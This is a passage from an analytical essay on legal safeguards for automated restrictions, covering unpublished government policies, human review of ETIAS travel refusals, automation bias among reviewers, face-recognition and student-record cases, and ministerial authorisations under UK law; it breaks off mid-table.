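The leading authority on unpublished policy is the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), which concerned the detention of foreign prisoners awaiting deportation after finishing their sentences. Home Office caseworkers made these decisions without software. Since at least 1991, the Home Office had published a policy that presumed release but allowed detention in some circumstances. In April 2006 the press revealed that the government had released more than 1,000 foreign nationals without considering them for deportation, and the Home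 Secretary resigned, as the New Law Journal recounts. The Home Office then adopted a near-blanket ban on release, which it applied in secret until September 2008 while keeping the old policy published.

Walumba Lumba, a Congolese man who had served a sentence for wounding, was due for release in June 2006. The Home Office instead detained him for almost 56 months, until he left the country voluntarily. Kadian Mighty, a Jamaican man convicted of a drug offence, spent more than two years in detention before he obtained bail.

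Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, found clear evidence that caseworkers had instructions to conceal the true reason for detention. They gave reasons that appeared to fit the published policy. A detainee could therefore receive a decision with reasons from an individual official and still not know which rule had decided his case. Naming the official on the decision would not have helped him, because the official was hiding the rule as instructed.

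All nine justices agreed that the Home Office could have a policy on how it would normally use its power to detain, but could not lawfully operate an unpublished policy that contradicted the published one and almost completely excluded release. Three justices thought the two men's claims for false imprisonment failed because both would have been detained even under the published policy. The majority held the Home Office liable because a person can sue for false imprisonment without showing any loss, and the government must prove that the detention it actually imposed was lawful. Showing that it could have reached the same result lawfully is not enough.

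A different majority of the court awarded each man £1, because the secret policy had made no difference to whether he was detained. The court sent back to the High Court the question of whether Lumba had been detained for an unreasonably long time.

According to the Law Gazette's *Damages*, the court in *Lumba* required publication of what a person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before the decision. The ruling did not create a duty to publish every policy, and Lord Dyson accepted that there might be compelling reasons, such as national security, to keep some secret. His test would suit automated restrictions well. A seller facing suspension needs to know the limit, the count against her and any exceptions, but not the source code, so giving her only a risk score would fail the test.

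The UK Human Rights Blog's *Purpose, policy and publication* (2011) argued that the judgment in *Lumba* went too far by raising policy to the level of delegated legislation, the binding rules that ministers make under powers from Parliament. It predicted that governments would respond with more boilerplate and less honesty. An authority that fears liability for breaking its published policy has an incentive to keep that policy vague. But a vague policy also makes refusals harder for officials to justify, and *Lumba* would still require the authority to reveal any precise unpublished rule that they apply.

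The Home Office went on using unpublished policies in later cases. After a court interpreted the Home Office's policy on victims of trafficking more generously than the department had intended, the department was free to amend the policy openly, as Graham (2024) points out in *Paused Policies, Secret Policies and the Rule of Law*. Instead it held back decisions. When people sued over the delay, it tried to settle by granting them leave to remain in the country rather than explain what it was doing, according to Mondaq's *What's going on behind the scenes*. The High Court ruled in January 2024 that this was an unlawful secret policy. The policy had affected more than 1,500 victims of modern slavery, according to JURIST's *UK High Court finds Home Office operated ‘secret policy’* (2024). It also treated similar people differently, because those who sued could obtain leave while others waited.

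In *R (on the application of TK) v Secretary of State* (2026), the Upper Tribunal found an unwritten practice unlawful. When victims of trafficking needed to stay in Britain for treatment with no specified end date, caseworkers gave them 12 months, though the published policy allowed up to 30 and told caseworkers to consider "all the available information". The tribunal held that victims could not argue against a rule they did not know about, and that caseworkers applied it so rigidly that they could not use evidence for a longer or shorter period. Publishing the rule would have let victims argue against it, but would not by itself have made caseworkers apply it less rigidly.

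The practice had run for about nine years, according to *Upper Tribunal finds Home Office unlawfully operated secret policy* (2026) by Garden Court Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the victim. It came to light only because he had already gone to court over his own 12 months, and the Home Office accepted that it had disclosed the practice too late. In March 2026 the department reconsidered his case and granted him four months.

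The Home Office sends victims a questionnaire before making a decision. Since December 2025, the questionnaire has stated that 12 months is "generally considered" appropriate when victims cannot show how long treatment will take. The word "generally" leaves room for the exceptions that *British Oxygen* requires. The department did not add the figure to the main policy, so an adviser who reads only that document still won't find it.

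## Rules that may admit, people who must refuse

A policy that allows exceptions needs someone to consider them, but few organisations can afford to have a person read every file. A compromise is to reserve human review for cases in which someone could lose out. Software may grant an account or a travel permit without anyone's approval, but if its checks find a possible reason to refuse, a person applies stated criteria and decides.

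*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) sets out such a rule for humanitarian aid, where software increasingly ranks households by need. The system may queue households for people to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own".

### Why grants and refusals differ

A wrong refusal hurts the applicant, while a wrong grant usually hurts someone else. If a border authority turns away a harmless traveller, she loses her trip and the money she spent on it, but if it admits a dangerous one, the harm falls on his victims. Likewise, when a marketplace admits a fraudulent seller, buyers bear the loss.

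This difference alone does not show that refusals deserve more care, since a victim's injury can be far worse than a missed holiday. The argument also depends on wrong grants being easier to correct than wrong refusals, which they often are. A traveller with a permit still has to pass a border guard, and a marketplace can suspend a fraudster once buyers complain, but a refused applicant may get no second look unless she objects. The argument is weaker where a wrong grant does permanent harm, as when a ride platform accepts a driver with a history of violence. Such a platform has good reason to have a person check the applications its software would accept.

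The drawback of this arrangement is that it delays people, but only those the software flags. Suppose a million travellers apply and the software flags 30,000, of whom 29,000 are harmless. The 970,000 others get their permits in minutes, while the 29,000 wait. Someone who shares a name and date of birth with a wanted person may wait again with every new application. Airlines and hotels would press for more staff if everyone had to wait, but they have less reason to do so for three travellers in a hundred.

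### The European travel authorisation, step by step

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) allows automated approvals but requires a person to decide any refusal. It is meant for visitors who do not need a visa for short stays in 30 European countries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) created the system and sets out the procedure.

A Canadian nurse planning a holiday in Rome, for example, fills in an online form with her identity, passport, address, level of education and type of job. The form also asks about criminal convictions, stays in war zones and orders to leave a country. Software then compares her answers with European and Interpol databases, including the Schengen Information System, through which European states share alerts about people and documents. It also checks a watchlist of people the authorities suspect of terrorism or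 other serious crimes, or expect to commit them.

A further check uses screening rules to compare the nurse with risk profiles. A profile can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and type of job. It may not be based solely on sex or age, and it may not use information that reveals a person's race, religion or political opinions. Anyone can read these limits in the Regulation, but the nurse cannot learn from them which combinations would count against her.

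If nothing matches, the system issues the permit and no official sees the application. The European Union expects this in the vast majority of cases.

If the nurse's details match a record, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, have 12 hours to check whether the record is about her. If it belongs to someone else and there is no other match, they delete the match and the system issues the permit. The Central Unit cannot refuse her a permit.

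If the match is correct, or doubts about her identity remain, the file goes to the national unit of one member state. This is usually the state that supplied the matching record, or otherwise the state where she plans to stay first. How much freedom its officers have depends on what the software found:

| What the software finds | What happens next |
|---|---|
| No match | The system issues the permit. |
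| A passport that the Schengen database lists as lost, stolen or invalidated | The national unit must refuse. |
| A Schengen alert that bars the person from entry | The national unit must refuse. |
| An earlier overstay, refusal of entry or refused visa | The national unit assesses the risk and decides. |
| A "yes" to a question about convictions, war zones or orders to leave | The national unit assesses the risk and decides. |
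| A match with the watchlist | The national unit assesses the security risk and decides. |
| A match with a risk profile | The national unit must assess the person individually and may not decide automatically on the match. |

When another member state supplied the record, that state's unit has 60 hours to give an opinion. The responsible unit must refuse if the opinion is negative, and no reply within the deadline counts as a favourable opinion. Europol, the Union's police agency, has the same deadline when it supplied the record. An officer may go against Europol's negative opinion but must record why.

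The ETIAS file must record which staff member assessed the risk and the justification for the decision, though the applicant may never learn that person's name. A refused applicant receives a notice stating the ground for refusal and can appeal in the member state that took the decision. But if that state refused because another state objected, the officer named in the file had no choice, and the person who objected works for a different government.

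The compulsory refusals also show how little a human decision can involve. An officer who finds a correct entry-ban alert can confirm that it concerns the applicant but cannot consider whether the ban is fair. In a speech on automated decisions, Biltgen (2024), a judge at the EU Court of Justice, recalled a case about two such alerts, which German authorities had entered against foreigners married to citizens of member states. Neither alert had a reason recorded in the database. The Court held that, as spouses, the two had a right to enter, which a state could deny only if they posed a genuine threat, and that an unexplained alert was not enough to establish one.

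The ETIAS Regulation protects such relatives by requiring the national unit to find out why an alert was entered and to disregard it if the reason was a risk of illegal immigration. Other applicants do not get this protection. If another state has entered an alert against one of them by mistake, a person will refuse the application, but the applicant's dispute is with the authority that entered the alert.

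None of this has happened to anyone yet, because ETIAS is not operating as of December 2026. The launch date slipped from November 2023 to 2024, then to 2025, then to the last quarter of 2026, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. In August, *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) linked the latest delay to technical problems and long queues at the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings digitally.

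El Cronista's *Nuevo permiso para entrar a España sin visa* reported in November that the Union was not accepting applications and would announce the start several months ahead, so a launch this year is not possible. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* reports that the president of the European Commission has told member states to expect the launch in 2027, but the Commission has not set a date. Nobody therefore knows how many applicants the software will flag or how often officers will refuse them.

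### Why the EU Court required fixed criteria and human review

The Court of Justice has already ruled on a similar system, which uses airlines' passenger booking records. An EU directive requires national passenger information units to run these records through software to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The software compares the records with existing databases and with criteria fixed in advance (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged its country's law on these checks, and in June 2022 the Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly (case C-817/19).

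According to the news service IEU Monitoring, the Court allowed comparison only with databases of people or objects that the authorities seek or have placed under alert. It also barred the units from using self-learning systems that can change the assessment without human intervention or review. For example, a unit might look for passengers who book late, pay cash and change planes on a route that smugglers favour. A person may revise those criteria after studying the results, but the software may not start ignoring the cash payments and giving more weight to the route on its own.

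The second safeguard is that an officer must review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Many earlier matches had turned out to be wrong, and the Court considered the system justified only if this review worked properly. It also required states to give officers clear rules and objective criteria for the review, so that they treat similar passengers alike.

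The Court linked the two safeguards, fixed criteria and human review. If nobody can say why a self-learning program picked out a passenger, the officer has nothing specific to check, and the passenger cannot tell whether it is worth going to court. Fixed criteria make it possible to explain the match, but someone still has to establish whether a passenger who booked late and paid cash has done anything suspicious. A state that provided only one safeguard would breach the judgment.

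The judgment does not require states to publish the exact criteria or show them to passengers beforehand, but passengers must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to sue. A judge can examine the criteria later, and so can the passenger unless state security prevents it. This protects people less than the published limit in the marketplace example, which a seller can check in advance. Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023) warns that people may struggle to understand how risk models affect a decision, and may find it even harder to challenge bias in the models.

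On paper, ETIAS has both safeguards. Staff at the Central Unit define and revise the risk profiles, and an officer must assess each person who matches one.

### How sorting shapes the result

A person who must approve every refusal still sees only the cases that the software sends. Two nurses might have the same job, travel history and plans, but only one lives in a city that a risk profile includes. The nurse who lives elsewhere gets her permit at once. The nurse in the listed city must wait for an officer, who may ask for her employer's name and further documents, and may find a reason to refuse her that would have applied equally to the other nurse. Even if the officer judges the file fairly, the software has determined which nurse can be refused. The British visa streaming tool similarly gave some applicants closer scrutiny.

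This can also distort the evidence behind the profiles. The Regulation requires the Commission to define risks partly from statistics on groups with unusually high refusal rates. But ETIAS refuses only people it has first flagged, so a group that matches more profiles has more chances to be refused. Those refusals could then seem to justify flagging the group again. The Regulation requires a review of the risks at least every six months and regular audits of how the screening rules affect fundamental rights. An audit could test for this by having officers assess flagged applications mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, without knowing which were which. If they found the same share of problems in both sets, the profiles would be adding delay without identifying risk.

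The SCHUFA judgment's test of strong reliance may also cover this kind of sorting. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the Hamburg data protection commissioner applied this reasoning to software that sorts job applications or selects patients for medical studies. In the commissioner's view, organisations can no longer treat such scores as suggestions and must show that reviewers examine the output independently. If officers refused nearly everyone who matched a certain profile, the profile would in effect determine the decisions, regardless of the Regulation's provisions on individual assessment.

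Sorting matters even more when a programme cannot help everyone. Nowak cites Novissi, an aid programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to rank households and reach the poorest 29 per cent. In its rural evaluation, it missed 53 per cent of the households it should have reached. A human review queue would not help such a household if the money ran out before a reviewer reached it. Nowak's own system builds its queue within a fixed budget, so the order matters even though the software never rejects anyone. He does not treat human oversight as a guarantee, and he has not yet trained the system on real data.

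Travel permits are not scarce in this way, since granting one does not leave fewer for others. A traveller low in the queue only has to wait longer, but the delay can make her miss her trip.

### When waiting amounts to refusal

ETIAS must normally decide within 96 hours. If the national unit asks for more information on the fourth day, the applicant has ten days to reply and the unit then has another 96 hours, so an applicant could wait 18 days. If the unit also invites her to an interview, the wait could reach about 29 days. The Union expects to interview fewer than one applicant in a thousand, but a request for documents alone could ruin a trip that begins next week. The nurse would miss her flight to Rome and have no refusal to appeal.

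The consequences of a missed deadline also differ. If a consulted state or Europol does not answer within 60 hours, its silence counts in the applicant's favour under the Regulation. Article 32 requires the responsible national unit to decide on time but does not grant the applicant a permit if the unit is late. Extending the favourable rule to that unit would protect applicants from delays at an understaffed office, but it might also admit someone whom an officer had good reason to examine further.

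Delay has a different effect on an account that already exists. If the marketplace blocks a flagged seller "pending review", the software has already imposed the restriction that a person was supposed to approve, as happened with Uber's temporary deactivations.

A platform that follows the middle position strictly would have to keep the account open until a person decides, and its customers would bear the risk of a slow review. It could still allow emergency blocks that lapse unless an employee confirms them within a day. A driver would then know how long he could lose work without a human decision, and the platform would have to employ enough people to meet the deadline.

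## Whether a human approver catches the system's mistakes

Even with enough reviewers to decide every flagged case on time, a platform may restrict the wrong accounts, because reviewers do not always notice when the software is wrong. The harm depends partly on how many of the software's mistakes reach them, and even accurate software can make many.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A platform has 10 million accounts, and 10,000 of them break a rule. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the accounts that break the rule and 0.5 per cent of those that do not, which gives 9,500 correct flags and 49,950 false positives. About five in six flagged accounts belong to people who have done nothing wrong, despite the low error rate, because honest users outnumber rule-breakers by almost a thousand to one.

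At two minutes per flag, review takes about 1,980 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. Assuming for now that the reviewers approve every correct flag, the platform wrongly restricts 4,995 people if they clear 90 per cent of the false positives and 34,965 if they clear only 30 per cent.

The platform could instead use a stricter threshold, so the detector flags only the accounts it scores as most suspicious. Suppose it then catches 80 per cent of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 0.02 per cent of everyone else.

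| Arrangement | Rule-breakers missed | People wrongly restricted | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold, reviewers clear 90% of false positives | 500 | 4,995 | 1,980 |
| Looser threshold, reviewers clear 30% | 500 | 34,965 | 1,980 |
| Stricter threshold, no review | 2,000 | 1,998 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold, reviewers clear 90% | 2,000 | 200 | 330 |

With no review, the stricter threshold wrongly restricts fewer than half as many people as the looser one does with careful reviewers. Those reviewers would have to clear 96 per cent of the false positives to match the stricter threshold. But the looser threshold catches 1,500 more rule-breakers. For each extra rule-breaker it catches, the platform wrongly restricts about two more people if reviewers are careful and about 22 more if they are careless.

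Whether two is too many depends on what the rule-breakers do and how much harm the restriction causes. A platform might accept two to stop people who threaten to kill others, particularly if it can restore a blocked account within a day. Two would be hard to defend for stopping spam if the restriction ended someone's livelihood.

Reviewers also clear some rule-breakers by mistake. If they clear 10 per cent of the rule-breakers the system flags, the looser threshold's advantage falls from 1,500 rule-breakers to 550, and at about 16 per cent it disappears.

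The last row of the table combines both methods. The stricter threshold produces about a sixth as many flags, so a platform that still paid for 1,980 hours could give each case almost twelve minutes instead of two.

### What research on reviewers has found

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews research on whether people can oversee algorithms as policies require. Green concludes that the vast majority of it suggests they cannot do so reliably. A common reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the case less closely. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. An employee who suspends the seller with the unscanned parcels, even though the courier's receipts are in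 the file, makes an error of commission.

People sometimes override an algorithm's advice. Green cites experiments in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate overall, but people usually misjudged when to depart from it. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

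The evidence on detention applies only partly to named sign-off, because a judge can detain someone the algorithm would release, while an approver who can only sign or refuse cannot restrict anyone the software has not flagged. The approver can still be more lenient towards some groups than others, so people can be treated unequally even when every override helps the person flagged.

Some obvious remedies have also worked poorly. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice has worked better. Green calls this promising but doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem.

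Green's review summarises many studies without pooling their results, so "vast majority" is his own judgement of the literature. Some of the studies used laypeople or simulated decisions, and their results may not carry over to an experienced fraud investigator. Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, of a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home because of neglect or abuse. Staff there overrode many of the tool's errors.

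*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies that combined people with AI. On average, the combination performed significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Performance fell on tasks that involved making decisions and rose on tasks that involved creating something. It also fell where the AI was better than the people and rose where it was not, which helps to explain when human review improves decisions.

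Wilson and colleagues infer that improving a model may worsen outcomes when people review its decisions. That is possible, but comparing the human-AI combination with the AI alone sets a high standard, because the combination can fall short of the AI and still do better than people working without it. The comparison also measures performance on a task that the researchers defined in advance. An employee who learns of a seller's warehouse fire can improve on the detector's decision, but if she sees only the account records, she is repeating a task at which the detector may be better.

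### Checking faces in supermarkets

From February to September 2024, the retailer Foodstuffs North Island tested face recognition technology (FRT) in 25 New Zealand supermarkets to spot shoppers whom stores had placed on watchlists for harmful behaviour. Two people checked each match. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the cameras scanned almost 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches.

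These reviewers had an easier job than those in the worked example. Each supermarket averaged about one alert every three days, and about seven in ten alerts led to a confirmed match. During the trial, the company also raised the threshold from a 90 to a 92.5 per cent likelihood that the images matched, which left staff fewer doubtful cases to judge.

Staff who checked the matches still missed some mistakes. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) gives nine cases in which staff approached someone they had misidentified, including two in which they asked the shopper to leave. One woman whom staff wrongly removed from a supermarket in Rotorua took a claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. She told RNZ (2024) that she swore at the staff but also showed them three forms of identification, and that they treated the technology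 as "worth more than my word and my ID and photo". If her account is right, the staff followed the match even though they had independent evidence of her identity.

The company attributed all nine misidentifications to human error, but human checking was the safeguard meant to protect people from false matches.

The number of errors staff missed is also uncertain. The company reported one misidentification and said that in four other cases staff had established the customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, objected to this description. All five cases followed an incorrect match. The company had spoken to only about half of the people who triggered alerts, so nobody knew how many of the other matches were wrong.

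The Commissioner's inquiry later estimated that the checking process had failed in up to 13 cases, according to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post that quotes the inquiry's report. In a further 104 cases, store notes were unclear or incomplete. In 31 of these, staff recorded approaching the person but not whether there was a match. Sagen adds the two groups to get 117 potential failures, which is a reasonable upper limit. She later drops the word "potential", but an incomplete note does not show that staff approached the wrong person.

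These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of false alerts that staff caught. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and staff wrongly acted on 13 others, they caught about 98 per cent, above the 96 per cent that reviewers needed in the worked example. If the 104 badly recorded cases were also failures, the share falls to about 82 per cent. The true share could lie outside this range, because some unconfirmed alerts may have been correct and some confirmed matches may have been wrong without anyone noticing.

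The inquiry found that the trial complied with New Zealand's privacy law and that the technology was effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. But according to its report, as quoted by Sagen, the technology most likely made false approaches more common, because staff approached more people overall. Even if the review stopped most false alerts, staff could still approach more innocent shoppers than before.

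The Commissioner also required human checks because the software's developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, and he could not be confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly. But according to written evidence to the UK Parliament, people as well as algorithms make disproportionately more errors with some demographic groups. The same evidence reports that most people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces and believe the task is easier than it is, and that showing operators a match score can bias them towards a confident mistake. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

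The New Zealand staff may have done better because they had fewer alerts to check and the company corrected faults as it found them. After two harmful misidentifications, the company changed the threshold, the standard for watchlist images, the rules for checking alerts and the training, and no further harmful incident followed, according to the inquiry quoted in Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. With so many changes and only two earlier incidents, it is impossible to say which change helped or whether the improvement was partly luck.

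### Checking names in student records

In spring 2025, the United States checked foreign students in bulk using simple name matching. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps a record of each foreign student in a database called SEVIS, and a student whose record is terminated can lose the right to remain in the country and study. According to AIP's *Student Criminal Alien Initiative*, in mid-March the Department of Homeland Security compared about 1.3 million student records with the National Crime Information Center, a federal database of crime-related information. The comparison produced about 16,000 hits, which officials reduced to about 6,400 by removing false matches.

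Officials removed about 9,600 false matches, which was a considerable correction. But they were checking whether the student and the person in the crime database were the same. This did not establish whether that person had done anything that justified ending their status. According to Inside Higher Ed, 20 ICE agents and several contractors ran the names, and many of the students had only minor infractions such as traffic violations, often without a charge.

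The department sent the roughly 6,400 names to the State Department, which used them to revoke more than 3,000 visas, Bloomberg Tax reported from a court hearing. After the State Department returned the list, thousands of student records were terminated en masse. Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, found that the State Department took about fifteen minutes to decide on the lists and that the only individual check was of identity, according to the magazine Reason. If those fifteen minutes covered all 6,400 names, officials handled about seven names a second.

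The people involved at several stages therefore left the main question unexamined. A federal court in Connecticut considered claims by students including three doctoral researchers, two at Yale and one at the University of Connecticut. According to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), ICE had terminated their records without explanation, and none had a conviction that would warrant losing their status. An official could have found that they had no such conviction by comparing each student's file with the legal standard.

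Four students at Michigan universities said in a complaint that they had never been charged with or convicted of a crime in the United States. The reason given in their records was that a criminal records check had identified them "and/or" that the government had revoked their visas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE revoking student visas for without notice or rationale to universities*. A student could not tell from that wording whether to dispute a mistaken identity, explain a police encounter or ask about a visa.

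At a hearing on 29 April, Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, confirmed to a judge that the initiative behind the checks was not in writing anywhere (*Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing*, 2025). Akshar Patel, the student who brought the case, had been charged with reckless driving, but the charge was dismissed. The judge remarked that officials could have asked universities to look into the hits, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Feds reveal how immigration squad targeted thousands of foreign students*. A university would know whether a student was still enrolled, and could have asked the student what had happened to the charge.

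Students and the courts corrected the mistakes that officials had missed. Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports that judges had ruled against the government in dozens of cases by 25 April, when the Justice Department said ICE would restore the records, at least temporarily. In May, Judge White blocked further terminations nationwide while the litigation continued. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) quotes his finding that the government had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously".

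The two cases differ in too many ways to serve as a controlled comparison. The supermarket staff had few alerts and a narrow question, which they could answer by comparing two images with the person in front of them. The American officials had thousands of names and checked the one thing their databases made easy to check. A better identity check would not have helped Patel, because the charge really was his.

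### What an approver needs

Whether approvers have enough time is the easiest condition to check, using the same arithmetic as for the 400 couriers. If the staff cannot handle the workload, a stricter threshold for flagging cases gives them more time for each one, but more rule-breakers escape. Extra time helps little if the approver can examine only the score.

The approver also needs information that the software did not use, such as the seller's reply or the outcome of a student's charge. Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who forms a judgement independently of a system and one whose judgement depends on what the system shows her. They give the example of a radiologist who examines the image and the patient's history after software flags a possible abnormality. Both kinds of reviewer can have the same formal power to approve, but the first offers a more independent check.

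Organisations can protect that independence by having the approver record a provisional view before she sees the system's recommendation, as in the experiments Green found promising. For face matches, they can hide the percentage and show only the images. A second checker should also decide without knowing what the first one said. If each checker misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, compared with one in ten if the second copies the first. Real results will usually fall between these figures, because a blurred photograph can mislead both checkers.

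The approver must also have the authority to refuse a restriction, at least when the facts do not meet the criteria. An official who may only confirm that a name belongs to a student cannot stop a restriction that has no legal basis.

An approver's authority can be weaker in practice than on paper. Green notes that some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override an algorithm. This can discourage careless overrides, but if agreeing requires neither, a tired employee with a long queue has a good reason to agree. Asking for a short reason whether employees agree or override would remove some of that pressure.

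An organisation can test whether its own reviewers catch errors by mixing past cases with known correct answers into the queue, without telling reviewers which they are. Suppose it includes 200 cases the system wrongly flagged, and reviewers clear 180. Their estimated rate of catching these errors is 90 per cent, give or take about four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish them from reviewers who clear 30 per cent. The test must also include known rule-breakers, or someone who cleared every flag would get a perfect score. Reviewing 400 test cases at two minutes each would take about 13 hours, a small addition to the 1,980 hours in the worked example.

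Cases with known answers may be the easy ones, and they will not include false positives that everyone missed. The organisation should therefore also give a random sample of recent decisions to examiners who have not seen the original score or outcome. These examiners can contact the people affected and look for evidence that the first reviewer did not have.

That sample must include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software. In the worked example, the careless reviewers cleared 14,985 flags, all of them correctly, so an audit of overrides alone would find no mistakes. They also approved 44,465 restrictions, and 34,965 of those were wrong, so a random sample of 100 approvals would contain about 79 errors.

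How often reviewers override the software is a poor substitute for such an audit. Green reports that European and British regulatory guidance treats very frequent agreement with software as a sign that a decision is really automated. But the careless reviewers overrode about a quarter of the flags, which might look like independent judgement. With the stricter threshold, perfect reviewers would override only a fifth, because the software would send them fewer mistakes.

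An audit also needs the evidence that the approver saw. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out stronger checks than the company used at the start of the trial. The threshold is now 93 per cent, and staff may act only if two trained people confirm that the faces are reasonably identical. The system stores the names of the people who verify matches. For auditing, head office keeps information about each alert for three years.

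The system deletes the shopper's image at midnight on the day it was taken, and head office does not receive a copy. An auditor can later see who approved a match but cannot repeat the comparison unless the shop's separate security footage survives. Prompt deletion protects shoppers' privacy, and keeping every image for three years to improve audits would sacrifice much of that protection. The company could instead have a third person check a random sample of matches before midnight and keep only the result of each check.

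Green wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their justification for public review and approval. Private companies have no obvious equivalent to public approval, but they can test whether their reviewers catch errors before they give the software any power over accounts. If reviewers cleared only 30 per cent of the wrongly flagged accounts, the platform would know to raise its threshold before anyone lost an account.

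## Ministers' personal powers and rules for classes of people

Many statutes give "the Secretary of State" the power to detain people or refuse them entry. An official usually makes the decision, and English courts have accepted this since 1943, although the wording suggests that the head of the department approves it personally.

### Who decides when the law names a minister

In 1943 the Court of Appeal decided *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*. An official at the Ministry of Works had requisitioned Carltona's food factory under wartime regulations. The company argued, among other things, that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so responsible officials normally exercise their powers for them. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own. Lord Greene expected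 Parliament to provide the check, because ministers must answer there for what their officials do and for giving important work to someone too junior.

Under the Carltona principle, officials can make decisions in a minister's name, so someone who receives a letter beginning "the Home Secretary has decided" cannot tell from it who considered their case. The official who made the decision answers to their superiors, and the minister answers to Parliament for it even though he may never have seen it.

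Lord Greene was writing about human officials. For social security, Parliament expressly provided for software in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the Secretary of State's decisions. An official is responsible for the computer but need not look at individual claims.

Some statutes require the minister to act in person, and the UK Supreme Court considered how to recognise them in *R v Adams* (2020). In 1973 the authorities in Northern Ireland detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. He was convicted in 1975 of twice trying to escape. A 1972 Order allowed detention if it appeared to the Secretary of State that the person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. The Secretary of State or one of two kinds of junior minister then had to sign the detention order. A junior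 minister had signed Adams's, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered his case.

The Supreme Court quashed the convictions because the detention had been unlawful. Lord Kerr pointed out that the 1972 Order separated deciding from signing. A junior minister could sign, but only the Secretary of State could decide. Lord Kerr also gave weight to the seriousness of detention without trial, and he saw no evidence that considering each case would have overburdened the Secretary of State. Adams's detention order had a valid signature from a named person with authority to sign, but it was unlawful because the right person had not made the decision, and no court said so until almost 47 years later.

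Lord Kerr's point about workload matters for automated restrictions because a minister can read the files of a few hundred suspected terrorists, but not those of every visa applicant.

### A signature for one case or for thousands

British equality law lets ministers avoid this problem. Section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 bars public bodies from discriminating in their work, and the Act defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. But paragraph 17 of *Equality Act 2010, Schedule 3* (2010), as amended up to April 2024, permits discrimination on grounds of nationality or ethnic or national origins, but not colour, in most immigration functions.

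The exception protects "a Minister of the Crown acting personally" and anyone who follows an authorisation that a minister has personally given for "a particular case or class of case". Immigration legislation, or rules made under it, can also authorise discrimination for a class of case.

If a minister reads one traveller's file and decides that officers should question her more closely because of her nationality, that is a personal decision about an individual. If the minister instead signs a document that lets officers question everyone of that nationality more closely, the law also treats this as a personal act, even though the minister has not read anyone's file. The document creates a class-based rule, meaning one that covers a category of people, and officials then decide whom to apply it to.

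Paragraph 17 does not require the minister to publish an authorisation, set an end date or show evidence for it. A minister who uses this power badly can still face questions in Parliament or a challenge in court, but both are easier if people know what the authorisation contains.

### What ministers authorised

The exception dates from April 2001, when race discrimination law first applied to immigration control. Ministers used it from the first day, through the Home Office's *Race Relations (Immigration and Asylum) Authorisation 2001* (2001). The minister, Barbara Roche, had placed a copy in Parliament's library three days earlier, according to *HC Deb 30 March 2001 vol 365 c847W* (2001) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. She said that officials would still decide each application on its merits and that the authorisation mainly concerned the process.

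She made a second one within weeks and named the groups it covered in a written answer, reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 01 May 2001 vol 367 cc625-6W* (2001). These two authorisations can be compared with later ones from 2011 and 2013:

| Authorisation | What it allowed | Whom it covered | How long it was to last | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2001 | Closer examination of passengers, priority for some asylum claims, and work permission for certain exchange schemes | Nationalities with evidence of immigration breaches, groups with many unfounded or similar asylum claims, and members of the schemes | Until revoked | The text |
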